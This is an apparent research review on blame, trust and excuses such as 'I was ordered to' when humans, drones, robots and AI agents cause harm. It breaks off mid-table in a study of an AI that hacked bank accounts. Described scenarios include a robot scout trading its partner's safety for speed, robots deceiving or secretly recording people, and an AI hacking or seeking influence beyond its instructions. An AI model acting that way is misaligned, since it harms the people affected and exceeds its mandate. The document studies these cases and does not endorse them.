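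Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, avoided this problem by giving different prods to different participants. For ethical reasons, the task was much milder than Milgram's. Participants saw pictures of groups of people and had to choose one of five negative adjectives for each group (University of Queensland, 2014). Over 30 trials the groups became increasingly appealing, which made insulting them harder to justify. When participants faltered, they received a prod modelled on one of Milgram's.

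Participants went on longer and were more likely to finish the more a prod appealed to the goals of science, and they stopped sooner the more it resembled an order. Haslam and colleagues concluded that people in such experiments are "engaged followers", who do something unpleasant because they believe in the project and identify with its leaders.

The result is suggestive, but it rests on only four phrases, which differ in more than one way. "You have no other choice" is untrue when said to a volunteer who is free to leave, so it may fail because it's false or rude rather than because it's an order. The task also didn't hurt anyone, and people may respond to orders differently when they can hear someone screaming in the next room.

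Milgram's results can still reasonably be read as obedience. In Kelman and Hamilton's theory, people obey a legitimate authority because they fear punishment, feel a bond with the person or institution giving the order, or find that the order fits their own values. Only the first reason has much to do with being commanded. Someone who continues because a scientist says the experiment requires it is still doing what an authority asks, and might have refused the same request from a stranger. On this view, Haslam and colleagues identified the kind of obedience at work rather than showing that there was none.

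Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, analysed 91 recordings of interviews with Milgram's volunteers that took place minutes after the experiment. Volunteers who had gone to the end tended not to cite a commitment to science as their reason. They gave several other explanations, often presenting the situation as unpleasant but harmless. Their explanations may not be what moved them, and the setting invited them to defend themselves. Still, the appeal that best persuades people to take on a harmful task may not be the reason they later give for doing it.

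Milgram's volunteers were deciding whether to take part, so their nearest equivalent in the housing example is a clerk whom the AI agent asks to carry out its decision. The agent might persuade the clerk more easily with "the agency must keep its funds for the families in greatest need" than with "my supervisor instructed me". The family is in the position of the man receiving the shocks. It never volunteered for the agency's mission, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether an appeal to that mission would persuade it.

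### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

Tyler's own research is about people who, somewhat like the family, have to live with what police officers and judges decide. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police or courts had treated them fairly tended to see these authorities as more legitimate, even if they hadn't got the result they wanted. People who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported breaking the law less often.

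In Tyler's account, people judge a procedure by whether they could state their case, whether the official was neutral, applied the rules consistently and treated them with respect, and whether they trusted the official's motives. An AI agent that cites a policy may seem consistent, but citing the policy doesn't let the family state their case.

Tyler's work suggests, though, that a short citation can sometimes be enough. In his review of Kelman and Hamilton, he argued that leaders couldn't lead if they had to justify every instruction, so groups depend on some willingness to obey without much explanation. This seems to conflict with the workplace evidence that people want an adequate explanation, but trust built up earlier may account for the difference. A tenant whom an agency has treated fairly for ten years may accept "the rules require it" from its AI, while someone new to the agency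 may want to see the rule.

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996), a review by Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld, combines results from 45 independent samples, including employees and people who had been to court. They found that the fairness of the procedure made relatively little difference to how people responded when they got what they wanted, and a good deal more when they didn't. Brockner and Wiesenfeld point out that this also means a bad outcome does less damage when the procedure is fair.

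One explanation is that people look for a reason when an outcome is bad, as fairness theory also supposes, and the procedure gives them one. A family whose payment continues has no reason to ask how the agency decided. The finding is about procedures that people had experienced or read about, so it applies to merely mentioning rules only if the listener takes the mention as a sign that someone followed them.

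James Gibson (1989) challenged the claim that fair procedures lead people to go along with decisions they hate. He studied political disputes, such as whether a Nazi group should be allowed to march, and found that people's views of an institution's procedures had little effect on whether they would accept an unpopular ruling. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that the effect was indirect, because fair procedures make an institution more legitimate, which makes people more willing to accept its rulings. The dispute was partly about statistical models, but the topic may also have mattered, since a Nazi march raises a question of principle that a parking fine doesn't.

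### When a ruling offends a moral conviction

In *Limits on Legitimacy*, Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle (2009) tested how people respond to an authority when they object on moral grounds. They hypothesized that people with a strong moral conviction about an issue believe that rights and duties come from something more basic than rules and institutions. If so, these people should judge an authority by whether it gets the answer right and give little weight to its standing or procedures.

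In January 2006, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzales v. Oregon* that the federal government couldn't use drug laws to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die under Oregon's law. Skitka and colleagues used this ruling as their test, surveying a nationally representative sample before it and the same people again afterwards. The first survey asked how legitimate people thought the Court was and how far their views on assisted suicide reflected their moral convictions.

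People who opposed assisted suicide on moral grounds tended to find the ruling unfair and were less willing to accept it as binding, while those who supported assisted suicide on moral grounds tended to accept the ruling. Opponents tended to react this way regardless of how legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. The ruling also made the Court seem less legitimate to people whose convictions it had offended.

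Moral conviction therefore raised acceptance among supporters and lowered it among opponents. The supporters would presumably have welcomed the same answer from anyone, so their acceptance is not good evidence of deference to the Court. A survey that counted only how many people accepted the ruling could not have separated those who respected the Court from those who simply agreed with it.

Skitka and colleagues couldn't assign moral convictions at random, so people who had them may have differed from others in ways that the survey missed. Other research suggests that courts can do more to win acceptance. After the Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election in favour of George W. Bush, Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence found no sign that the Court had lost legitimacy, and argued that existing loyalty to it had made the decision easier to accept. Many people may have seen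 the disputed vote count as a question of law or party advantage rather than right and wrong, even if it made them furious.

### Predictions for an AI that cites an authority

The My Lai polls don't clearly contradict Skitka's result, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Most Americans took the orders into account, even though killing unarmed villagers violates about as strong a moral conviction as people have. But pollsters asked them about punishing the man who had carried out the act, while Skitka and colleagues asked about accepting the authority's decision. Someone can think an order monstrous and still feel that the lieutenant shouldn't go to prison for it alone. Many respondents may also have had a competing conviction that soldiers ought to obey.

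| Research | If the harm is mild | If the harm offends a moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| My Lai surveys | Not tested | The order reduces blame for whoever obeyed, but few people come to see the act as right |
| Haslam and colleagues on Milgram's prods | Citing a shared purpose gets people to take part more readily than citing an order | Not tested; citing a purpose probably fails if people reject it |
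| Tyler on legitimacy | People accept the decision with little explanation if they already trust the authority | Trust in the authority may carry less weight than the listener's own morality |
| Brockner and Wiesenfeld on procedures | Signs of a fair procedure make only a small difference | They help more as the loss grows, if people object to the loss and not to the principle |
| Skitka and colleagues on the Supreme Court | The authority's standing can help | Its standing adds little, and the decision may damage it |

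The predictions in the last two rows diverge as harm gets worse. Suppose a hospital's AI agent refuses a dying patient's request for a lethal prescription and explains that state law forbids it. If the patient is frightened of pain but has no settled view of assisted suicide, the refusal is a severe loss, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests that evidence of a fair procedure, such as a doctor's review of the request, could make a real difference. A patient who believes that the dying have a right to choose will probably see the law as part of the wrong, and citing it more fully is unlikely to help.

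Even the second patient might not blame the AI, for the same reason that many Americans didn't want Calley punished. That depends on whether people make the same allowance for a machine as for a subordinate, who has a duty to obey and faces punishment for refusing. Calley told the court that a soldier who disobeyed an order in the face of the enemy could be put to death. An AI agent can cite the same kind of order, but it can't as easily claim that it feared punishment for refusing.

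## An AI and a human pilot under the same command to launch a strike

Many Americans thought Calley's orders reduced his share of the blame, but they may not make the same allowance for a machine. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017) put an AI and a human pilot in the same dilemma under the same commanders. Their three studies test the effects of having an AI as the actor and an authority behind the act. They don't test the effect of citing that authority, because neither the AI nor the pilot explains the decision.

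### Launching or cancelling

Participants read about a military drone on a surveillance flight over a terrorist compound. Two suicide bombers are about to leave for a crowded area, where they will very likely kill dozens of civilians. A missile would almost certainly stop them, and military lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. Then a child appears, playing just outside the compound, and a computer simulation estimates an 80 percent chance that the missile will kill the child.

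Malle's 2019 slides, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, give the wording of the scenario. In some versions, an Air Force pilot controls the drone remotely. In others, the drone is fully autonomous, or an AI "decision agent" makes the decision. The decision-maker either launches or cancels the strike, and participants rated how much blame the decision-maker deserved for that choice, from 0 to 100.

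The commanders in this story approve the strike but don't order it. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), a later paper on how robots' appearance affects moral judgment, describes the approval as an order. The difference matters because a pilot who launches with approval can't easily use a lack of choice as an excuse, but can try to justify the launch by arguing that people entitled to judge the strike had found it acceptable.

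More than 80 percent of participants thought the decision-maker should launch the strike, whether it was the pilot, the drone or the AI. Participants blamed the pilot considerably more for cancelling than for launching, but they blamed the machines about equally for either choice.

### What the 7.2 points mean

The first study recruited 720 people. Malle and colleagues reported its main result after "controlling for main effects". A main effect is an overall difference that doesn't depend on the combination of agent and decision. People might blame machines more than humans whatever they do, and PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports an experiment with another dilemma in which they did. People might also blame both agents more for cancelling the strike. To see whether the pilot's decision affects blame more than the AI's does,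 a researcher subtracts both overall differences and looks at what remains.

The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. On average, the pilot and the AI each get 40 points of blame, while cancelling the strike gets 45 and launching it gets 35.

| Case | Blame people give | Blame the averages predict | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot cancels | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| Pilot launches | 30 | 35 | −5 |
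| AI cancels | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| AI launches | 40 | 35 | +5 |

People blamed the AI equally for launching and for cancelling, at 40 points each, though a reader who looks only at the last column might think they blamed it more for launching. Each agent's positive and negative figures have to cancel out because the subtraction removes that agent's average.

In the first study the remainder was 7.2 points each way, with more blame for the pilot who cancelled and less for the pilot who launched. The effect was small (d = 0.22, measured in standard deviations). It shows that the choice between launching and cancelling affected blame differently for humans and machines. It can't show whether the pilot gained credit by launching, lost credit by cancelling, or both, because the calculation makes the two figures equal in every case.

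Citing approval from above might protect an AI from blame if such approval reduces blame for people who go along with it. An AI that carried out a harmful decision would gain less from citing approval if its main effect is to increase blame for people who defy it. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* emphasises blame for defiance, since people blamed the AI less than the pilot for going against the commanders.

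For the pilot, the raw difference between cancelling and launching was larger than it appears from the corrected figures. According to Malle's slides, it was 0.55 standard deviations in the first study and 0.58 in the second, which had 549 participants and produced the same pattern. A third study, with 556 participants, varied how closely the decision-maker was tied to the command structure.

In the new version of the story, the pilot checks again with the lawyers and commanders, who confirm that either option is supportable and authorise the pilot to decide. This pilot received only 8.5 points of extra blame for cancelling, compared with more than 20 for the ordinary pilot. The third study also included a less autonomous drone, which people judged more like the human pilot.

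### The theory behind the inference

Malle and colleagues used Malle's theory of blame, in which blame for a deliberate act depends on how well the agent's reasons justify it. Two agents can therefore do the same thing and receive different amounts of blame.

In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) later distinguished both blame and wrongness from norm judgments. Norm judgments are about what someone may or should do, and people typically make them before the act. Judgments of wrongness already take the agent's reasons into account. In Malle's example, it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection.

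Blame also has a social purpose. Voiklis and Malle's *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* argues that moral judgments help a community regulate behaviour, and that the community expects those judgments to be fair and based on evidence. Someone who blames a pilot may have to defend that judgment to others, and an obvious reply is that the commanders had approved the strike.

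*AI in the Sky* explains the difference in blame by elimination. Participants wanted the pilot and the machines to do the same thing, the decision had the same consequences in each version, and each decision-maker acted deliberately. Any remaining difference in blame therefore had to come from the reasons people imagined for the decision and how well those reasons justified it. A pilot who launches the strike is justified in part by acting in line with superiors, and a pilot who cancels it loses that justification. People don't think of a machine as part of the same command structure, so the blame it receives depends much less on whether it follows the commanders or defies them.

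Participants' own explanations lend this some support. After rating blame, they explained their ratings, and the researchers counted references to the command structure. In Malle's slides, the share of respondents who mentioned it reached 37.5 percent for the human pilot in the first study and 35.6 percent in the second, but didn't exceed 21 percent in any version with a machine. Still, most people didn't mention command even for the pilot, and the reasons people give after a judgment may not be what produced it.

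### Weak points in the argument

The claim that people expect the same of humans and machines rests on asking whether the agent should launch. The answers show which option people prefer, but not how strongly they think the agent is obliged to take it. Someone could want both the pilot and the AI to launch but believe that only the pilot has a duty to respect the commanders' judgment. A pilot who cancelled the strike would then break two norms, while an AI that cancelled it would break one. This is close to Malle and colleagues' explanation, but it attributes the difference to the duties people recognise rather than the justifications they accept. If so, the answers about launching wouldn't rule out a difference in norms.

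People's expectations of humans and machines differ in some other dilemmas. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes an early experiment in which people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and a later one in which the type of agent did not affect judgments of wrongness. The matching expectations in the strike story may therefore be specific to that story.

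A bigger problem is that Malle and colleagues excluded participants from the analysis if they denied that the machine was a moral agent. According to Malle's slides, this removed 27.5 percent of those who read about the AI and 48.6 percent of those who read about the drone. The excluded participants said that it was just a machine, that it had no free will, or that its human programmers were to blame.

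Excluding them makes sense for comparing humans with machines that people consider blameworthy, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about how people in general see machines. Someone who blames the programmers presumably sees the drone as fully under human direction, and the study removed many such people before finding that the rest seldom thought of machines as part of a command structure. The claim that machines are outside the chain of command by default therefore applies, at best, to people who already treat the machine as an agent.

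The exclusions also weaken the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but the machine groups then lost many more people than the pilot group. Those who remained in the machine groups may have been unusual in ways that affect blame, such as being more likely to judge by outcomes.

The third study is the best test of the command explanation, because it changes the authority and keeps the human pilot. But the added sentence frees the pilot to decide, and readers also learn from it that lawyers and commanders consider cancelling supportable. People may have blamed the pilot less because cancelling no longer defied anyone, or because experts had endorsed it. Approval from above matters in either case, but only the first reason has much to do with obedience.

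One of the key interactions also reached only p = .07. If there were no real effect, a result at least that strong would appear about 7 percent of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5 percent. The finding still counts as evidence because it points in the direction the theory predicts, but the exact drop from 20 points to 8.5 is too uncertain to rely on heavily. In the 2019 slides, the idea that justifications make the difference is still a "working hypothesis".

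The pattern of blame for the less autonomous drone was closer to the human pilot's, which fits the command explanation if readers saw the drone as taking direction from the commanders. But this is hard to reconcile with *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), which found that people judged machines more like humans when they saw the machines as having *more* agency. Perhaps people judge a machine like a human subordinate either when it seems to have a mind or when it seems to answer to a superior. The two studies varied different things, so they can't show whether this is right.

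### Leniency in a mine

If people imagine more justifications for humans, the difference should also appear in scenarios without commanders. Malle's group had already looked for it in a scenario set in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards a wall, and can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one miner.

*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, by Scheutz and Malle, cites a 2015 experiment as background to a new study. People in that experiment blamed a human far more for diverting a train than for doing nothing, with average ratings of 60 and 12. For a robot, the averages were 40 and 29. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, found parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan, so the tendency to blame robots more than humans for failing to intervene is not confined to Americans.

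In the mine case, people put little blame on the human for doing nothing, whereas they put extra blame on the pilot for calling off the strike. A general sympathy for people who refrain from killing can't explain both results. One difference is that commanders approved the strike, which slightly supports the command explanation. But the strike also differs in involving terrorists and a pilot whose job includes launching missiles.

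Malle suggests that in the mine scenario, people put themselves in the repairman's place, feel how hard it would be to sacrifice someone, and find it understandable that he couldn't. They don't do this for a robot. This explanation doesn't involve authority. When the researchers added that the robot "struggles with the difficult decision", the difference in blame for inaction shrank from about 0.60 standard deviations to 0.25, although this too compares results from different experiments.

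The leniency also does not appear in every version. Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story so that hitting the single miner slowed the train, which made his death the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Among 199 participants, blame averaged 41.6 points for diverting the train and 21.5 for doing nothing, with no detectable difference between human and robot. Scheutz and Malle noted that the new text also put more emphasis on the lives saved, which might have contributed.

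### Whether the command explanation survived

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest thing to an outside test of the command explanation. It reports four experiments, with 2,150 participants in total, in which a hospital doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The doctor gives an actual order, whereas the strike story involves only approval. Participants were more accepting of the human nurse who carried out the order than of the robot that did. The command explanation predicts this result if obedience earns humans more credit than machines.

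The nurse evidence isn't decisive, because every version included the doctor's order. People may dislike a robot forcing medicine on someone whether or not a doctor told it to. They also preferred both human and robot nurses to refuse and respect the patient's wishes, so the order didn't make obedience the better choice for either. Defying orders brings a pilot more blame but wins a nurse approval, so how much an order helps the person who obeys it evidently depends a good deal on how people feel about the act itself.

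Because humans stood at the top of the command chain in the strike studies, Laakasuo and colleagues tried replacing the human supervision with a fully automated system, and the results stayed the same. Automating the hierarchy might be expected to weaken any special justification people grant humans for belonging to a human hierarchy. But participants may have seen the automated system as representing the hospital, so the nurse would still have been following legitimate instructions.

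They also suggested that the results of the strike studies may arise because people think computers make better decisions and so accept whatever an AI decides. That could explain why the AI got less blame than the pilot for cancelling. But on its own it would lower blame for launching too, so it doesn't explain why the choice between launching and cancelling affected the pilot's blame more than the AI's.

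*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) offers a stronger challenge to the idea that machines stand outside the chain of command. In its story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot, either an experienced human or an AI that can make its own decisions, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Nobody ordered or approved the killing.

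The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, found the act about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.89 standard deviations, and held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by 0.65 standard deviations. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general was about the same in both versions. Participants seem to have shifted some responsibility from the AI pilot to the general, which suggests they saw the AI as part of the chain of command.

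The two findings are compatible if command affects people's judgments of the superior and the subordinate differently. People may see an AI pilot much as they see a weapon, as something the general sent and must answer for, and so hold the general more responsible. But a weapon owes no one obedience, so people would not credit it for doing what its superiors want or accuse it of insubordination when it doesn't. In the housing example, a family could blame the supervisor more because the agent was an AI, yet give the agent no credit for following instructions. No experiment has yet tested this combination directly.

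Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found less difference between how people blame humans and machines. In their first two studies, people blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that conformed to one, whether the agent was a human or a machine. In their third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. This suggests that people don't generally blame humans and machines differently. They could still do so when they think that a norm, such as respecting a commander's decision, applies only to the human.

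The pattern in the strike story held up when the same researchers repeated the study, but the command explanation remains only a plausible account of one military dilemma. The mine story also supports the broader idea that people more readily imagine justifications for humans than for machines. In that story, though, the justification is the difficulty of the choice, and the effect depends on how the story is told.

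Malle and Scheutz (2021), in a chapter also called *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, concluded from this research that a machine will have to state its reasons if people can't work them out for themselves. Stating them might supply a justification that listeners would have assumed for a human. However, the participants in *AI in the Sky* already knew from the story that lawyers and commanders had approved the strike, and they still blamed the machines almost the same amount whether or not the machines went along with it. An AI that only cited the approval would therefore have told them nothing new. It might have to explain why the approval should count for a machine as it does for a pilot.

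## A robot scout that puts the mission before its partner's safety

The pilot and the AI in the drone studies never explained themselves, so people had to imagine their reasons. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), a robot leads someone towards an explosive and then explains why. The experiment therefore tests an AI's explanation of its own action. Nobody gives the robot an order, so authority is only faintly present, through the mission's goal.

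Forty-four students, nearly all Dutch, played scouts in a simulation that looked like a first-person shooter game. They had to search an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible, and they knew there were explosives around. A partner with an explosives sensor walked ahead of them and, three times during the mission, told them which way to go. Half had a human soldier as their partner and half had a four-legged robot. A researcher in the next room controlled both, though students with the robot thought it was acting on its own.

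Students rated their partner three times. They gave the first rating after the partner had guided them safely around an explosive. They gave the second just after its next instruction had led them within a few metres of an explosion, which startled them but did no damage. They then walked on, and the partner explained what had happened and gave a third instruction. The students gave their last rating before they knew the outcome of that instruction.

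Each student played two missions with the same type of partner and heard a different explanation in each. In one, the partner blamed an error, saying "I failed to advise you correctly" and "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had chosen to recommend the quickest route "because we had to keep moving" and "we were losing time." Both times, the partner added that it knew it had exposed the student to danger.

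### What the two explanations repaired

Kox and colleagues divided trustworthiness into three parts: ability (whether the partner is a competent guide), benevolence (whether it would act in the student's best interest), and integrity (whether it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles). The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with human and robot partners combined.

| Explanation and rating | After a safe start | After the explosion | After the explanation |
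|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the error explanation, all three ratings rose. Benevolence and integrity returned to roughly their starting levels, and ability partly recovered. After the choice explanation, only ability rose. Integrity hardly changed, and benevolence fell further, meaning students thought the partner cared even less about them than they had right after the explosion.

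The recovery in ability ratings is the least secure of these results, because every student heard an explanation. By the last rating, they had also walked on for a while without another explosion, which may have restored some confidence in the robot regardless of what it said. That would fit with ability ratings rising by a similar amount in both missions. It's harder to explain the benevolence ratings this way, since they rose after one explanation and fell after the other.

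*When Robots Say No* (2025) did compare a robot that explained its refusal with one that didn't. In a firefighting game, a robot teammate declined to help the player immediately, and trust recovered better over time if the robot gave its reason. So explaining probably helps a robot somewhat, as it helps a manager. However, this robot only withheld help and didn't lead anyone into danger.

Students judged the human and the robot almost identically. Kox and colleagues had expected them to judge the robot more harshly for errors and the human more harshly for choices, but found neither difference. With only 22 students in each group, the experiment could probably have detected only a large difference. Both partners were also figures on a screen that spoke the same lines and couldn't hear a reply.

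If the similarity is real, it may be because the partner stated its reason. Malle's group thinks people blame machines and humans differently because they imagine different justifications for them. When a soldier and a robot both say they were short of time, people have less need to imagine a justification. This is speculation, but if it is right, the difference in the drone studies arose partly because the pilot and the AI gave no reasons.

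### Why citing the mission is a justification

In Scott and Lyman's terms, the partner that chose the quickest route offers a justification. It accepts that it gave dangerous advice, but argues that the need for speed made the risk worth taking. It could have offered an excuse instead by saying that headquarters had picked the route. "We had to keep moving" is slightly closer to an excuse, but the partner doesn't say who or what made them keep moving.

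The error explanation is harder to classify because it combines a concession ("I failed") with an excuse (the weak sensor). Some students accepted the excuse by treating the partner and its sensor as separate things, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting the failure turned the explanation into something like an apology. The result resembles the workplace finding that excuses outperform justifications, but the apology may account for some of the advantage.

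The two explanations also contain different facts. Students who hear about the weak sensor learn that the danger was an accident, while those who hear about the quickest route learn that the partner took the risk on purpose. Learning this could lower their ratings of the partner's benevolence, however good its reason was. To test whether the reason helped, an experimenter would need a third partner that admits choosing the dangerous route but gives no reason. Students might have rated the partner that was losing time higher than that one.

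After such an explanation, the student knows that this partner will trade safety for speed and may be right to trust it less with decisions of that kind, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily a failure. Kox and colleagues similarly say the aim should be for people to trust a robot as far as it deserves. In the housing example, a family that reads "the agency must keep its funds for the families in greatest need" learns that the agent puts other families first, so even an honest message could make the family more suspicious of the agent's next decision.

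The partner's line is also a weak test of an appeal to a principal's goal, because it never mentions the mission, although Kox and colleagues describe the partner as putting the mission first. Students knew that speed was part of their task, so they could connect the line to the mission themselves, but those who didn't would have understood only that the partner was in a hurry.

If the robot had instead cited orders, saying "Command told me to take the quickest route," the choice would have been someone else's, and students might have had less reason to conclude that the robot didn't care about them. But an order to hurry doesn't explain why the robot, knowing the route was risky, didn't warn them. Students could reasonably have held that against it. They might also have lost trust in whoever was in command, but the experiment included no questions about the commander.

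Students may also have trusted the partner less because it revealed its priorities only after the explosion. Kox and colleagues suspect that students saw this as a kind of dishonesty, which could be why their trust in its integrity did not recover. In an earlier study, the researchers found that an agent lost less trust over bad advice if it had said beforehand how certain it was. Stating priorities in advance might work similarly. If so, an AI agent would do better to announce a policy before acting on it than to cite it for the first time when somebody complains.

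These results don't show whether people would have gone along with the partner, because students had to stay close to it and couldn't choose their own route. The closest measure of acceptance was a question about whether they would take the same partner on another mission. After the choice explanation, the average answer was 2.5 out of 5 for both the human and the robot. After the error explanation, it was 2.8 for the human and 3.2 for the robot, but the difference between explanations wasn't statistically significant. Students clearly liked the partner less when it had chosen to put them at risk, but they may not have been much less willing to work with it again.

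Kox and colleagues acknowledge that soldiers might have reacted differently from students, because their training may teach them to put the mission before their own safety.

### Explaining an act and defending it

Other research on robots is more favourable to justifications. In work from 2023, Malle and Elizabeth Phillips found that justifications can restore trust and reduce blame after a robot violates a norm, according to Rosero and colleagues' *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024). Phillips and Malle extend the claim in a 2025 paper listed by Brown University, *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement*.

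These researchers use the word "justification" narrowly, to mean an appeal to a norm important enough to make an act appropriate even though it broke another norm. For example, someone who praises a depressed friend's terrible haircut can justify the lie by the duty to support a friend. "My sensor was too weak" and "I was programmed that way" are not justifications in this sense, because they only explain what caused an event such as an explosion.

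"I was ordered to" certainly explains why the machine acted, but it defends the act only for a listener who thinks that the order deserved obedience and that a machine can have a duty to obey. A listener who sees the machine as a tool will hear a statement of cause, much like the one about the sensor.

Rosero and colleagues asked people to supply the justifications themselves. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a care robot lies to an elderly woman about her dead husband. In the second, a robot housekeeper in a rented holiday home secretly records the guests. In the third, a robot in a home goods store says it is in pain while it helps move something heavy, and a co-worker has to take over. Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and answered the question "How would you justify what the robot did?"

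Participants mildly approved of the lie (22.7 on average), disapproved of the claim to be in pain (−39.3) and strongly disapproved of the recording (−74.6). For the lie, 58 percent offered one of the common justifications, usually that it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. For the recording, 24 percent did so, and for the claim to be in pain, 27 percent. Another 28 percent of those who read about the claim to be in pain answered that the robot was only programmed or couldn't deceive anyone, which explains its behaviour without defending it.

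People seem to have found a justification most easily when the robot broke a norm for the benefit of the person it deceived. The housekeeper robot's recording served the owner of the house, and 111 of the roughly 160 people who read that story said the owner or manager had been deceptive too. The scout that hurries its partner past an explosive is more like the housekeeper than the care robot, since one party bears the risk and another gets most of the gain. This could be why its justification did so badly while those studied by Malle and Phillips did well.

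This is only a possible reconciliation, because the three stories differ in many ways besides who benefits, and there was just one story for each kind of deception. People may also have offered more justifications for the lie because they minded it less. As Rosero and colleagues point out, a justification that participants think up might not be credible if the robot offered it. But if the pattern holds, an AI agent that cites its principal's mission will persuade people mainly when the mission benefits them. If a bank's fraud-detection system froze an account, the customer would understand equally well whether the stated reason was to protect the bank's money or their own, but would probably resent the first reason more.

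People who have lost something may care more about getting it back than about why they lost it. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) had a robot repeatedly let participants down during a joint task, through poor performance or a moral violation. The robot then apologised, denied the violation, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation worked best for both trust and willingness to collaborate again, and an agent that only cites an order does not offer any.

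### Reasons that sound wrong from a machine

A good reason can also fail because of who gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, tested an explanation that is ordinary from a person but odd from a robot. Participants imagined that a stranger or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie, explaining that it had been eating with friends and had some left over. In half the versions, the stranger or robot also offered them two dollars to eat the cookie. Overly generous offers tend to make people suspect hidden motives and risks, which the researchers call "phantom costs".

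The 292 Americans in the analysis rated how plausible it was that the speaker had just eaten cookies with friends. The average rating was 5.45 out of 7 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible people found the story, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the speaker, and the less likely they were to eat the cookie.

Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but didn't vary it independently of the speaker. Participants rated it only after deciding about the cookie, so some may have called the story implausible because they had already refused the offer. The robot's odd story also didn't put everyone off. When the analysis controlled for plausibility, people were more likely to accept the cookie from the robot than from the human. Plausibility also seemed to affect acceptance less for the robot, but that difference was no longer significant when the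 researchers included nine outliers. The stakes of accepting a cookie are also much lower than those of a decision that causes an injury or a loss of income.

The distinction behind the study, between sufficient and plausible explanations, is still useful. Whether an explanation is *sufficient* depends on what it has to explain. Having leftover cookies may explain why someone offers a free cookie, but not why they offer two dollars with it. An explanation's *plausibility* depends on who gives it, and many human excuses, such as exhaustion or having a family to feed, would be implausible from an AI agent.

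People expect machines to follow instructions, so "I was instructed to" may be one of the few excuses that sound more natural from an AI than from a person. The scout's explanations were equally natural from either partner, since soldiers and robots both run short of time and both carry sensors that fail. But even an explanation that everybody believes can be insufficient, and "I was instructed to" doesn't explain why anyone gave the instruction.

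### An AI that says it was ordered to do harm

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people react differently to an AI that harms someone when it says it was ordered to than when it gives another explanation or none. Several studies come close. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people blamed an AI more than the user whose instruction it was carrying out, but the AI didn't defend itself. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports a version of Milgram's experiment in which a robot gave the orders and 90 percent of participants followed all of them. That experiment didn't test whether people excuse a robot for following orders.

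*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* gives some reason to think an appeal to orders might work, because an agent that cites a superior presents itself as a subordinate. But having a low rank is different from citing it as an explanation, and people may be more sceptical of an agent that brings up its rank only after something has gone wrong.

People also make this excuse for AI systems. When explaining how much they blamed an AI system for a harm, some participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) wrote that it "was just acting based on how it was programmed".

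## An AI agent that does harm while carrying out a person's instruction

An AI agent that says "I was instructed to" may be telling the truth, but even if everyone believes it, the excuse helps only as far as people are willing to shift blame to whoever gave the instruction. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, which María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado published in March 2026, measures how much blame they shift. In the experiments, an AI acts on an instruction from an ordinary user with no official standing, and it never explains itself.

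### A bank hacked on request

Participants in the UK and the US read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Investigators traced the hack to a user, Henry Brown. In one version, he had told the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at that bank. In another, he had only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI worked out for itself that hacking was the best way. In a third, he had given no instruction but had mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence.

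About 160 people each read one version. They rated the AI and Brown separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

| What Brown said to the AI | Cause (AI / Brown) | Blame (AI / Brown) | Foreseeability (AI / Brown) |
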